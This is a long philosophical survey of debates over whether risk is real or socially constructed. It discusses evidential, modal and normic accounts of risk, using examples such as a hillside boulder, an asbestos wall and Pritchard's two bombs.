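| Slovic: danger is real but risk is constructed | The assessment of the risk | A quark, although he concluded more |
| Clarke and Short: people draw a line around what is dangerous | The classification | A quark |

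The comparison with a social category works only indirectly, because what people call a risk can change it only by changing how they act. Climbers who think K2 is dangerous train harder for it, which makes the climb less dangerous for them. But there is still a fact about how dangerous K2 is for climbers with that training, and the climbers could be wrong about it.

If risk is like money, it is real but depends on what people think. Someone who believes he has £500 in the bank when he has £50 is wrong, but there would be no money if nobody regarded anything as money. The comparison would therefore defeat realism about risk, which holds that risks exist independently of what anyone thinks.

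### From biased estimates to unreal risks

Slovic argued that because assessments of risk are social, risks are not real in the way dangers are. Möller tested this kind of inference on estimates of a country's oil reserves, which wishful thinking, politics and commercial interests can all bias. Suppose a ministry announces reserves of 10 billion barrels because it wants to borrow money, and the fields turn out to hold 6 billion. The bias in the estimate is no reason to think that the oil is unreal. Likewise, politics can influence an assessment of risk without making the risk unreal.

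The oil example does not show that risks are real, and Möller did not claim that his distinctions settled this. We already know that the ministry's estimate is about something in the ground, but the two sides disagree about whether an estimate of risk is about anything similar.

### Whether a probability exists outside the calculation

A constructivist can reply that a probability, unlike oil, may not exist outside the practice of calculating it. The sociologist Mitchell Dean (not the Dean who wrote with Thompson) gives the basis for this reply in *Risk, calculable and incalculable*, a chapter in Lupton (1999). He held that risk is a set of ways of putting reality into a calculable form so that people can govern it, and he concluded that we cannot speak of incalculable risks. On this view, the gas leak was a danger to the tenant but not yet a risk, because nobody had included it in a calculation.

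The ministry's estimate can be wrong because engineers can pump the oil out and measure it. But nobody can measure a face worker's 4% risk that way, because by the end of the year he has either had an accident or not. His risk is 2% if we group him with all 1,000 workers, but it might be 7% if we group him with the other beginners at the coal face, and we can't learn from what happens to him which group was the right one. So if someone calls an assessment of his risk biased, a constructivist can ask what the unbiased figure would be, and the answer is likely to be somebody else's assessment, as Kaplan and Garrick would have predicted.

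De Finetti had also denied that probabilities exist independently of people, but he located them in each person's beliefs. The constructivists locate them in a shared practice of tables and rules, so they can more easily explain mistakes. An actuary who uses the wrong table makes an error whatever he believes, just as a bank clerk does when she credits an account with the wrong sum.

Lane, Klauser and Kearnes go further in *Reflections on ‘Critical’ Risk Research*, arguing that a risk calculation shows what people would have to make the world look like for the calculation to come true, rather than describing risk in the world as we know it. A calculation of flood risk, for instance, might hold only if someone keeps the river within its banks. But they also conclude that disasters should be more frequent than the calculations suggest, and give the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example.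 Here they are comparing the calculations with how often disasters happen, which requires a frequency that the calculations can be wrong about.

The comparison with money has a similar problem. A banknote is money in a country if everyone there accepts it as money, but everyone there could still be mistaken about how often the country's mines injure people. Shrader-Frechette argued that if every evaluation of risk were equally correct, insurance companies would go out of business. An insurer that charged the 400 face workers the surface rate would collect about £2,700 from them and pay out £16,000, even if every actuary in the country had approved its tables.

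This is a good answer to Mitchell Dean when we can count a group's accidents. It is less good for the single face worker, because 16 accidents among 400 people do not show that 4% is a fact about any one of them. It helps a realist even less when there are no past cases, as with core meltdowns in commercial reactors, which had never happened when Rasmussen's team began its calculations.

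## Hansson's mixed view and the dispute over definitions, 1998 to 2025

By the late 1990s, researchers who thought that risks exist in the world and researchers who thought that societies construct them had reached an impasse. The American sociologist Eugene Rosa hoped to end it by combining the best of both positions. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, Rosa (1998) joined realism about what exists with the view that some claims to knowledge about a risk are better founded than others. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, including people, "is at stake and where the outcome is uncertain".

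Suppose rain is washing away the soil under a boulder on a hillside, and a family is asleep in a cabin below. Their lives are at stake, and the boulder may or may not roll. By Rosa's definition, this is a risk even if nobody has ever looked at the boulder.

However, the word "uncertain" is ambiguous. If it describes a state of mind, a geologist who calculated that the boulder would fall at dawn would thereby remove the risk. If it means that nothing has yet settled the outcome, risks exist only if the world is not deterministic or if a deterministic world can contain real chances. Rosa wanted risks to exist whether or not anyone perceives them, so the second reading suits him better.

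### A state of the world without a size

The Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn thought Rosa's definition was a sound foundation for research but did not fit the way people use the word "risk". In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (2009), they objected that if a risk is a state of the world, we cannot call it high or low, or compare the risks of two options. They made the same objection to a definition Renn had proposed four years earlier, in which risk is an uncertain consequence. They instead defined risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, where the consequences affect something people value.

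The objection needs more argument, because states and events can have sizes, as fevers and storms do. Rosa could say that the boulder is a greater risk if more people are sleeping in the cabin or if the soil is looser. But loose soil matters only because it makes a fall more probable, and his definition does not mention probability. The definition supports the realist claim that risks exist whatever anyone thinks, but not the realist claim that their size is also independent of what anyone thinks.

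Aven later explained why uncertainty alone is also inadequate as a definition of risk. Suppose that about 5,000 people die on a country's roads every year, give or take 100. Next year's total is fairly predictable, so if risk were only uncertainty, road traffic would be a small risk. Adding severity to the definition avoids this result. But Aven and Renn did not say how to weigh uncertainty against severity, so their definition provides no scale for comparing risks.

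Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, replied that a definition that mixes what exists with what we know contradicts itself. He restated his view that risk is a state of the world, whether or not anyone perceives it. He might worry that if risk consists partly of uncertainty, and uncertainty belongs to people thinking about the boulder, then the family is at no risk until somebody thinks about it.

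In *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, Aven and Renn (2010) complained that Rosa had misdescribed their argument. They found his separation of the world from our knowledge attractive, but thought that his definition was one possible way of looking at risk and that it had difficulties theirs avoided.

### Whether the unknown is objective

In 2011, the three men published a joint paper on the status of the concept of risk. A year earlier, Aven had proposed a way of sorting definitions that makes room for both positions. He distinguished the concept of risk from the quantities in a model and from people's descriptions of a risk. For the boulder, the concept requires only that it may fall, that people may die, and that nobody knows whether they will. A model might add the proportion of similar boulders that fall in a year. A geologist's estimate of that proportion is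 a description of the risk, and so is her credence that this boulder will fall.

Aven argued that the concept of risk should not depend on a model or a degree of belief, because we face risks when we drive a car even if nobody has assigned any probabilities. He also thought that for some events the chance being modelled doesn't exist. There is no population of similar cases that could define the chance of a particular terrorist attack, so an analyst can only have a degree of belief about it.

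He also claimed that the uncertainty in his concept of risk is objective, at least in the sense that everybody agrees about it. Nobody with normal senses would dispute that the future is unknown, he wrote, and it is unknown regardless of what you know. It's true that this doesn't depend on what any one person knows, but the definition still refers to knowledge. If the geologist works out when the boulder will fall, the outcome is known to her but not to the family, and we have to decide whose knowledge counts. Everyone can also agree about something that depends on minds, such as money.

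Henrik Merkelsen, who joined the debate soon afterwards, thought that both sides had misunderstood the word "risk". He argued that part of its meaning is "probabilistic agency", which means that a risk involves someone who acts and considers the odds. A danger doesn't require such a person, so by his account the boulder is a danger to the sleeping family but not yet a risk. Rosa had treated the two words as synonyms in his main argument. Merkelsen added that Rosa's definition might be circular. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a stake as something "placed at hazard", and if "at stake" means "at risk", Rosa had defined risk as a situation in which something is at risk.

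Merkelsen argued against Aven and Renn that nobody can separate the concept of risk from its practical application and still follow ordinary usage. He concluded that risks are real only within a subjective ontology, meaning that they exist only because there are minds. Headaches exist in the same way, though it can still be a plain fact that someone has one.

Ordinary usage gives this conclusion only limited support, because many people would say that the family was at risk. Calling the boulder a danger instead does not settle the dispute between realists and their critics, since we can still ask whether the danger had a size before anyone thought about it, and what that size consisted in.

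### Hansson's two distinctions

In a 2010 article, Hansson rejected both purely objective and purely subjective views of risk as attempts to rid a complex concept of its complexity. He used two distinctions that people easily confuse, one between facts and values and the other between the objective and the subjective. He argued that risk contains all four, and that the task is to identify them in a given statement and understand how they combine.

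The harmless grass snake from Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objective part, because a person can be unsure whether it is poisonous without running any risk of poisoning. Conversely, a walker who picks up an adder, sure that it is a grass snake, runs a risk without feeling any uncertainty. Belief is related to truth in a similar way, since we can doubt something true or be sure of something false.

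Hansson compared risk to truth and uncertainty to belief, but only in part. The comparison is limited because a truth remains true when everybody knows it, whereas full knowledge seems to leave no room for risk. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, he pointed out that if we know for certain that a factory will explode, or that it will not, we have no reason to call the explosion a risk. On his view, a risk of snake poisoning requires both a snake that can poison someone and something we do not know.

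It is hard to say which facts are enough to remove a risk. A grass snake cannot poison the walker because its species has no poison. But suppose the adder is too cold to strike this morning, which is also a fact about the snake. If that removes the risk too, we seem to be heading towards saying that an adder poses a risk only if it is going to bite. The grass snake example persuades us because we treat the nature of the species as settled and the behaviour of one adder as open. Kaplan and Garrick needed a similar stopping point between what people know and everything there is to know.

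### Three chemicals that do equal harm

Hansson also separated the size of a harm from our ability to detect it. In his example, 1,000 people come into contact with each of three imaginary chemicals, and each chemical raises the rate of a different cancer by half a percentage point.

| Chemical | Disease | Cases expected without the chemical | Cases with it | What researchers can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
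| A | A rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 | Who the victims are |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 | That there are extra cases, but not whose they are |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 | Neither |

Each chemical gives five more people cancer. Doctors can identify A's victims because almost nobody else gets that disease, but they cannot tell which of the 15 leukaemia patients would have become ill anyway. Chemical C's effect goes unnoticed because the number of lung cancers in a group of this size typically varies by nine or ten from chance alone.

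Hansson was a little optimistic about how easily the effect in B could be detected. With 1,000 people and a normal rate of 1%, chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time, which is too often to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. With 5,000 people there would be about 75 cases instead of the expected 50, and the effect would be clear. This correction helps his argument, because studying more people makes the effect easier to detect without changing what the chemical does to any of them.

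An undetectable effect can still be known. If you pour a little hot water into a lake, no thermometer will show the difference, but you know from elementary physics that the lake is now warmer. Hansson used this point against the Health Physics Society, which in 1996 had advised against giving numerical risk estimates for radiation doses below a certain level and had said that zero health effects was the most likely outcome. He replied that undetectable effects can be large. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least a tenth of the normal rate. A common disease such as coronary disease kills about one person in ten, so something could raise that figure by almost a full percentage point, or nearly 10,000 deaths among a million people, without anyone noticing.

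The example is a strong argument against treating harms as unreal just because nobody can detect them. We can learn less from it about probabilities. The five extra lung cancers are events, and most people are already realists about events. We can't infer that each of the 1,000 people ran an extra risk of 0.5%, because the number of cancers would be the same if five of them had a gene that made the chemical certain to harm them and the other 995 were immune.

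### How values enter the measurement

Hansson held that values affect what we are willing to treat as known. He imagined checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knew it was not loaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he could sensibly say no even though the evidence had not changed, because a mistake would now kill him.

Analysts face a similar choice when they decide how much proof to demand. Scientists mostly guard against announcing an effect that does not exist. With a suspected fault in an aircraft engine, missing a real fault is the worse mistake, so it is better to delay the flight even on weak evidence. How strong the evidence is differs from how strong it needs to be, and only the second clearly depends on the stakes.

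Niklas Möller, who had distinguished the senses in which risk might be "constructed", argued that values also affect the measurement of a risk's size. That measurement is supposed to come before the decision about whether the risk is acceptable, in which nearly everyone agrees that values play a part.

He began with severity. To calculate the expected harm of road accidents, an analyst has to know how much worse one injury is than another, and it is not clear how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Analysts often avoid the problem by counting only deaths, but this is also a judgement, because it gives broken legs no weight.

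Möller thought that doubt about a probability could matter as well as the probability itself. In one example, villagers tell a traveller that the probability of an old jungle bridge collapsing is less than 1 in 10,000. A team of scientists carefully inspects another bridge and puts the probability at 1 in 5,000. Möller found it reasonable to feel safer on the second bridge, because much less about it is unknown. There is no agreed measure of this kind of uncertainty, so he suspected that analysts must rely on values when they include it.

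A follower of Ramsey can explain the traveller's preference without a separate measure. Suppose she gives 90% credence to the villagers' being right, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 10% to the bridge's being rotten, with a probability of 1 in 100. Her credence in a collapse is

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. By her own reckoning, then, the first bridge is several times more dangerous than the second. This explanation requires her to put a number on her distrust of the villagers, which people who take Möller's side doubt she can do in any principled way.

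Two of Möller's other examples concern what to count. Steel cables along a road stop cars from leaving it, but they are dangerous to motorcyclists. If the cables save 20 people in cars every year and kill four more motorcyclists, total deaths fall by 16, yet Möller doubted that this alone makes the road safer. He also imagined that many fatal crashes involving a single car were suicides. Driving between two cities might then be safer than flying if analysts leave out the suicides, but less safe if they include them.

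A realist can handle both examples by using separate figures instead of a single one. The cables have reduced the risk to people in cars and increased the risk to motorcyclists, and we can say so without deciding what is fair. The death rates with and without suicides are both facts, and which one we want depends on why we are asking. Values help us choose the question here without affecting the answer. Severity is harder to handle this way. We cannot work out from facts about roads or bones how many broken legs equal one death, so anyone who wants a total has to make a value judgement. Listing the injuries separately avoids the total, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as harms.

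Some defenders of objective measurement reply that every science relies on values such as simplicity and reliability, yet nobody thinks this makes mass or water a matter of opinion. Möller answered that risk analysis involves other values as well. With the aircraft engine, for example, the weight we give to missing a fault depends on how much we care about the passengers.

Möller also argued that experts cannot measure risk first and leave the evaluation to others. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. Möller contrasted such concepts with body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height, which people can calculate even if they disagree about whether an index of 26 is unhealthy. He thought risk was more like cruelty, which we cannot reliably recognise without understanding what is bad about it.

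Aven wanted to keep a decision-maker's preferences out of the concept of risk. He thought that the weighting of outcomes was largely arbitrary, and that analysts should be able to describe a risk even when the decision-maker refuses to state any weights. But the definition he wrote with Renn still refers to something that humans value, so values help determine which consequences matter, even though he tried to keep them from determining how much each one matters.

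Even if Möller is right, risk is not necessarily subjective. John McDowell and some other philosophers who defend thick concepts also believe in objective truths about value. A realist about risk could agree with them, but would then have to defend the objectivity of both values and probabilities.

### Whether someone has to draw the link

Åsa Boholm and Hervé Corvellec, two researchers in Sweden, proposed in *A relational theory of risk* (2011) that a risk is a relationship between a "risk object", such as the boulder, and an "object at risk", such as the cabin, which somebody values. People make the link between the two in their thinking when, in a particular situation, they consider the boulder a possible cause of harm to the cabin.

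This theory explains why the same thing can be a risk to one person but not to another. After a week of rain, the cabin's owner sees a large rock that might crush her house, while a hiker who has never noticed the cabin sees only a large rock.

Taken literally, the theory implies that a relationship of risk exists when the nervous walker thinks the grass snake threatens her ankle, because she has linked a risk object to something she values. Hansson would say that there is no risk of poisoning. The theory also implies that no relationship of risk exists before anyone has thought about the boulder, even though it may be about to kill the family.

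Boholm and Corvellec (2015), in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, wrote that the risk object threatens the value embedded in the object at risk, without adding that anybody considers it a threat. They may not have intended to change the theory, but the new wording reverses both results. The boulder threatens the cabin before anyone notices, and the grass snake does not threaten to poison the walker, whatever she thinks.

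Relationships don't generally depend on anyone identifying them. One town can be north of another before anybody has made a map. Someone must value the cabin for it to be an object at risk, but she need not know about the boulder, just as the tenant's interest in his life did not depend on his knowing about the gas. The relational view is therefore compatible with realism if the link is a causal threat, but not if it is somebody's judgement that there is a threat.

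Later writers mostly took the second path. *Risk, Danger, and Trust* describes the proposal as a theory of how humans construct risk, and calls attention to threatening relationships that are dangerous rather than risky. An unnoticed boulder might be one of these, which would bring the theory close to Merkelsen's view. Von Scheve and Lange (2023), in *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*, treat both ends of the link as "cognitive objects", meaning things as people think of them, so the link cannot exist before anybody thinks. They extend the theory to cases in which two people worry about the same risk object but have different things at stake. The cabin's owner and a railway company might both watch the boulder, the owner for her family and the company for its track.

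These accounts help explain why people disagree about risks. A realist can accept the explanations and still say that the boulder threatened the railway before the company knew about it.

### Risk science in the 2020s

Researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway, where Aven works, have continued to separate what exists from what we can know. Ylönen and Aven (2023), in *A framework for understanding risk based on the concepts of ontology and epistemology*, classified views about risk by whether they are realist or idealist about reality and, separately, about our knowledge of it. Under this classification, someone can believe that the boulder's threat is real while doubting that any assessment captures it.

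Aven took roughly this position in a 2025 podcast from the University of Stavanger. He said the sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that risks and perceptions of risk are the same thing "does not make sense". But he agreed that assessments of risk are social constructions, because people make them in a social setting and scientific procedures can reduce the social influence but not remove it. He denied that this makes the concept of risk a social construction too. He said that on Rosa's view of risk as an event, risk is to some extent objective, and the social influence enters when analysts describe how large it is.

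He also thought laypeople sometimes judge risks better than experts do, because experts may consider only probabilities and past data and overlook other uncertainties. He wanted analysts to state how strong their evidence is whenever they give a probability. Commercial flying causes about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, and the records behind that figure are extensive, but someone still has to judge whether they apply to future flights. For a new medical treatment, there may be no data on long-term effects. Aven said analysts should still address such effects, even though they cannot quantify them.

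Aven spoke of a gap between risk as a concept and our ability to measure or describe it. An example he had used in 2010 may illustrate this gap. An analyst in the 1970s puts the probability that an offshore diver will suffer health problems from diving within 30 years at 1%. Many divers later became seriously ill. Aven argued that the 1% had concealed how little anyone understood about what diving does to the body. On his account, the divers were at risk from their first dive, whatever the analyst believed. But if every statement of a risk's size is a judgement, the analyst's mistake was about the effects of diving, and there may have been no true figure to give instead of 1%.

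## Risk relative to evidence and risk as nearness of harm, 2000 to 2026

The analyst who put the offshore diver's risk at 1% could have been wrong about how far the evidence of the 1970s supported that figure, even if the world contained no true figure for the risk. Keynes had treated probability as a relation between evidence and a claim. The philosopher Timothy Williamson developed a modern version of this view in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), in which a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else.

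### Evidence as knowledge

On Williamson's account, the probability of a hypothesis h for a person is

P(h | K)

K stands for everything she knows, taken together. P measures how plausible hypotheses are before anyone has investigated anything.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, imagine someone who is about to drill into a wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders whether it contains asbestos. Suppose her only relevant evidence is that 30 of 100 similar houses nearby had asbestos in their walls. The evidential probability is then about 0.3. She is fond of the house and can't believe there is anything wrong with it, so her credence is 0.02. The builders finished the wall decades ago, so on Lewis's view the chance that it contains asbestos is now 0 or 1.

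On this account, a false belief is never evidence, because nobody can know something false. If the driller is convinced that the last owner replaced the wall, but he replaced only the one in the kitchen, her conviction does not lower the 0.3, although it would count in a theory that started from her beliefs.

The rule is awkward for things she does know, because anything in K has a probability of 1 and so carries no risk of being false. Hansson would not let anyone fire a revolver at his head even after he had checked that it was empty. If he knows that it is empty, the probability of a shot is 0 under the formula, and his refusal looks unreasonable. One possible answer is that he no longer knows it once his life is at stake. Another is that he knows the gun is empty without knowing that he knows. The second answer is compatible with Williamson's theory, on which people cannot always tell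 what they know.

That denial also means that the driller can be mistaken about her own evidence, and so about the probability. A realist should welcome this, since it means her opinion doesn't determine the probability. But the probability still depends on what she knows, so Williamson's probability describes a relation between the hypothesis and somebody's knowledge, not the wall alone.

Ramsey's complaint that he could not perceive such relations still applies to P, because Williamson gave no formula for calculating it. The lack of a formula matters a great deal when there are no similar houses to go by, but little when there are 100.

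### Whose knowledge

A retired builder across the road remembers lining nine out of ten walls in the street with asbestos board. The probability that a given wall there contains asbestos is 0.9 relative to what he knows. A laboratory could test a small sample from the wall, and the probability would be very close to 0 or 1 relative to its result. We need to decide which of these figures is the risk.

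The answer seems to depend on why we are asking. If we want to know whether the driller acted reasonably, what she knew matters most. If she wants advice, she should prefer the builder's figure to her own. If we think she was careless not to send off a sample, we are judging her by evidence she could easily have gathered. These three uses are compatible.

Ebert and colleagues hold that every judgement of risk refers to a body of evidence. If the speaker does not mention any, the context determines which evidence is meant, usually the speaker's own. In *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), Martin Smith, one of the three, defended this view with the example of a coin toss. Two people have bet on heads. The first has not seen how the coin landed and thinks there is a high risk of tails. The second has seen that it landed heads and thinks there is no risk. If risk were a property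 of the outcome alone, only one of them could be right, and it would have to be the second, who has better evidence. But by the same reasoning, someone with complete evidence would always be right, and every risk would be either as high or as low as possible. Smith concluded that both judgements are true, each relative to its own evidence.

Smith then changed the example so that the coin has two heads and neither person knows it. The first person now seems, in a sense, to have been wrong to think there was a high risk of tails, although her evidence supported it. His explanation was that we sometimes judge a risk relative to a person's evidence plus certain significant facts about the world, such as the coin's having two heads. The outcome itself can never be one of these facts, because then nothing with a low risk could ever happen.

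This gives the tenant who slept above a gas leak a reason to ignore the fact that nothing exploded in judging whether he was in danger. It doesn't settle which facts about the building are significant enough to include, so it still doesn't give his risk a single size.

### When the evidence supports only a range

Evidence may also be too poor to support one number. Decision theorists sometimes use an interval instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a probability of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose the driller has found two surveys of local houses. One found asbestos in 20% of them and the other in 60%, and she has no reason to trust either more. Williamson's formula gives her a single figure only if there is a single correct P. If several are equally reasonable, we may only be able to say that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.6.

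A range can leave a decision open. Suppose cleaning up after drilling into asbestos would cost her $1,000, and testing the wall would cost $450. Her expected loss from drilling without a test is between $200 and $600. If she uses the midpoint, $400, she should drill. If she uses the highest figure, $600, she should pay for the test. The choice between these rules depends on how cautious she wants to be, which she cannot learn from the surveys.

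Risks also become harder to compare. Suppose good evidence supports a probability of exactly 0.4 for her neighbour's wall. Her own wall does not seem more or less risky than his, but the two are not equally risky either. If they were, raising his figure to 0.41 would make his wall the riskier one, and 0.41 is still well inside her range. A realist about evidential probability can accept all this, since evidence can fail to support a precise figure whatever anyone thinks, but has to give up the idea that any two risks must be either equal or one larger than the other.

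### Whether exposure to a risk is a harm

In moral and legal philosophy, whether risk depends on chance or on evidence affects what people owe one another. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who swerves and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts she has wronged him. Rowe then asks whether the risk itself harmed Adam, even though he was uninjured. If it did, he might have a claim to compensation.

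The legal philosopher Stephen Perry holds that only an objective risk could be a harm. We can see the appeal of this by adding two witnesses. One sees only a swerving car, and on her evidence the probability that it will hit Adam is 1 in 5. The other knows that Beth always swerves away from pedestrians, and on his evidence the probability is 1 in 100. Both may be right about their evidence, but Adam is in only one condition. How badly off he is should depend on what is happening to him, not on how much a witness knows.

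Perhaps nothing meets Perry's condition. If the world is deterministic, and determinism leaves no chances between 0 and 1, the car was always going to miss Adam, so he ran no objective risk. A pedestrian whom Beth did hit had a chance of 1 of being hit, and it is hard to see what harm that chance did him in addition to his broken leg. Even if there are real chances between 0 and 1, a pedestrian who faced a 1 in 50 chance of injury and escaped it has no bruise and has lost no money. Someone who accepts Perry's condition may have to conclude that no risk is a harm.

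John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, defends the view that risk is relative to evidence. In his view, imposing a risk on people matters morally because it takes away some of their safe options and so limits their autonomy, even if nobody gets hurt. Similarly, a walker who happens to step over a hidden trap on a footpath has still lost the option of walking there safely. This account does not depend on objective chances, so determinism does not threaten it.

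But the trap takes away a safe option because it is really there. Suppose that, unknown to everybody, an engineer has fitted Beth's car with a device that prevents it from mounting the pavement. All the available evidence still points to a serious risk, but Adam's walk was perfectly safe. He seems to have lost only the appearance of safety, and he never noticed losing that. Oberdiek could count the device among the relevant facts, but this moves him towards Perry's view.

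Evidence seems better suited to Rowe's first question, whether Beth wronged Adam. She had every reason to think that she might kill someone and drove anyway, and the device doesn't change that. Her evidence seems irrelevant to whether she made Adam's life worse, because that is a question about Adam.

### Two bombs

All these views measure risk by some kind of probability. In 2015 the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued that this was a mistake, and asked readers to compare two bombs. An evil scientist has hidden each in a crowded area, and nobody can find either before it is due to go off.

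- The first will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The odds against this are about 14 million to one.
- The second will explode only if three things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup must beat the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen must spontaneously say a complete sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulated that the odds against all three are also 14 million to one.

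Pritchard thought the lottery bomb was "clearly far more risky". It needs only a few coloured balls to fall in a certain way, which could easily happen, whereas a great deal about the world would have to be different for the second bomb to go off.

Pritchard explained risk using possible worlds, the complete ways things might have been. A world is close to ours if little in ours would have to change to reach it. On his modal account, a risk is greater the closer the nearest world in which the bad event happens. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace 2024) gives the example of a person sitting on the roof of a skyscraper in a thunderstorm with a metal antenna, who is at high risk of being struck by lightning even if a strike is improbable.

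Pritchard's account puts risk more firmly in the world than any other in this debate, because how close a disaster is does not depend on what anybody knows. The account also seems to avoid the problem determinism poses for chance. Even if the past and the laws of nature settle every lottery draw, a world where the balls start a fraction of a millimetre from their actual positions is still very similar to ours. On this account, the tenant above the gas leak was at real risk, because one spark from the freezer would have been enough to ignite the gas.

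This holds only if there is a fact about which worlds are closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is far from clear how to define or determine the distance between worlds. If closeness depends on which differences we care about, then risk depends partly on us.

### How people judge the bombs

Ebert and colleagues doubted that the bomb cases refute the probabilistic account. People tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine, and it is easier to picture six lottery balls than the Queen starting to speak Polish. The stipulated odds are also hard to believe. When they asked a bookmaker about Newport County beating Manchester City by ten goals, he offered 5,000 to 1. If each of the three events had roughly those odds and they were independent, the second bomb would have a 1 in 125 billion chance of going off, making it about 9,000 times less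 likely to explode than the lottery bomb. A reader who implicitly corrects the odds this way will find the lottery bomb riskier on the probabilistic account too.

They also surveyed 105 British people online, using almost the same wording as Pritchard. They asked which bomb respondents would rather have near them, and also which was more likely to count as the greater risk.

| Answer | Which bomb they would rather face | Which bomb they thought riskier |
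|---|---|---|
| Lottery bomb | 17 | 34 |
| Second bomb | 55 | 10 |
| Neither | 33 | 61 |

The first column comes from the published results, and the second is calculated from the percentages and test statistics reported with them. Most people shared Pritchard's preference or had none, but a majority thought the risks were equal. Of the 55 who preferred to face the second bomb, 21 still called the risks equal, so a person's preference between two dangers is weak evidence of which they think is greater. Respondents saw both questions on the same page, which may have encouraged some to make their answers match.

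Pritchard had relied on the judgement that one bomb is clearly riskier, but only about a third of the survey's respondents shared it. This does not show that he was wrong, since most people could be mistaken.

### The wall that does contain asbestos

The modal account faces a more serious difficulty. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so anything that actually happens had the highest possible risk of happening. If the driller's wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as it can be. O'Sullivan and Mace add a neighbour who has the same evidence about his own wall, which contains no asbestos. On the modal account his risk is lower than hers, although both should take the same precautions.

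Pritchard replied in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022) that his critics had confused what risk is with how people should make decisions when they have limited information. The driller may reasonably judge that her risk is low and still be wrong, just as she may be wrong about any other objective feature of the world.

Smith did not think this helped. If a low modal risk of asbestos implies that there is none, she can't reasonably judge that the risk is low unless she can reasonably judge that the wall is clean. He compared this to telling her to go ahead as long as there is no asbestos in any wall in the neighbourhood. The advice is sound but useless, because she can't follow it unless she can tell whether her own wall is clean, and once she can tell, the other walls don't matter.

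She could spread her credence over the possible levels of modal risk, much as Kaplan and Garrick spread theirs over frequencies. She might give 0.3 to the highest possible level and 0.7 to lower ones. But then she would be basing her decision on the 0.3, which is an ordinary probability that the wall contains asbestos. Smith's objection is strong against using modal risk to make decisions, but weaker against the claim that nearness to disaster is a real feature of the world. Someone might want to know about that feature for other reasons, such as explaining why a pedestrian had a lucky escape.

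### What would need explaining

Ebert and colleagues proposed a third account, built on Smith's earlier work about what is normal. "Normal" here means needing no special explanation, rather than frequent. If your car doesn't start and you say "that's not normal", you are suggesting that something must explain it, such as a flat battery. If the weakest horse won the Grand National by ten furlongs, that would also need a special explanation. A particular set of lottery numbers coming up would not, even though it is very improbable, because some set has to come up.

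On this "normic" account, the size of a risk depends on the most normal world, given the evidence, in which the bad event happens. The more normal that world is, the greater the risk. The lottery bomb is again riskier than the second bomb. But abnormal things happen, so a wall can contain asbestos even though the risk was low, and the driller can judge the risk without first deciding whether the asbestos is there.

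Normic risk, like evidential probability, is relative to evidence but does not depend on opinion. Given evidence that someone left work on time to catch a reliable train, the normic risk that she missed it is low, even if she did miss it. Whether missing it would need explaining depends on the evidence about her and the trains, not on whether anyone wants an explanation.

A third bomb raises a problem for both this account and Pritchard's. It will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, which has odds of about a billion to one, so it is roughly 80 times less likely to go off than the first lottery bomb. But the balls could fall that way just as easily, and the result would need no more explanation, so on both accounts the two bombs are equally risky.

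| Account | Lottery bomb and second bomb | Lottery bomb and billion-to-one bomb | Asbestos risk in a wall that contains it | What the size of a risk depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Equal | Lottery bomb riskier | Can be low | The evidence |
| Modal | Lottery bomb riskier | Equal | As high as possible | How the world is |
| Normic | Lottery bomb riskier | Equal | Can be low | What would need explaining, given the evidence |

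### Whether risks add up

The accounts also differ over how to combine risks. Suppose the only ways you could be late for a meeting are that your car breaks down or you get stuck in traffic. The risk of each is low, so you conclude that the risk of being late is low. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning and point out that courts use something like it. To convict someone of theft, a court must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he took the property, that he meant to keep it and that he had no permission. The court applies this standard to each element separately.

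The reasoning is invalid on the probabilistic account. If each element has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 0.86. The probability that the defendant is innocent is then about 14%, although the doubt about each element is only 5%. The reasoning is valid on the modal and normic accounts. The nearest or most normal world in which at least one of several things goes wrong is also the nearest or most normal world in which some particular one of them does, so the combined risk is never greater than the largest single risk.

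This may suit courts, though one could equally conclude, as Ebert and his colleagues allowed, that courts should change what they do. It would be a disastrous way to assess the risk of a reactor. Rasmussen's team found the probability of losing electrical power by adding up the probabilities of the different ways of losing it. A plant with a thousand separate ways to melt down is surely more dangerous than a plant with one, even if all of them would be equally abnormal.

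Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson made a similar criticism of the normic account in 2024, on the grounds that risks add up. They proposed a theory on which a risk depends on both how close the bad worlds are and what proportion of all possible worlds are bad. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, answered that reinterpreting the normic account, especially what it means for a risk to be as high as possible, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

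### What people think they know about lotteries

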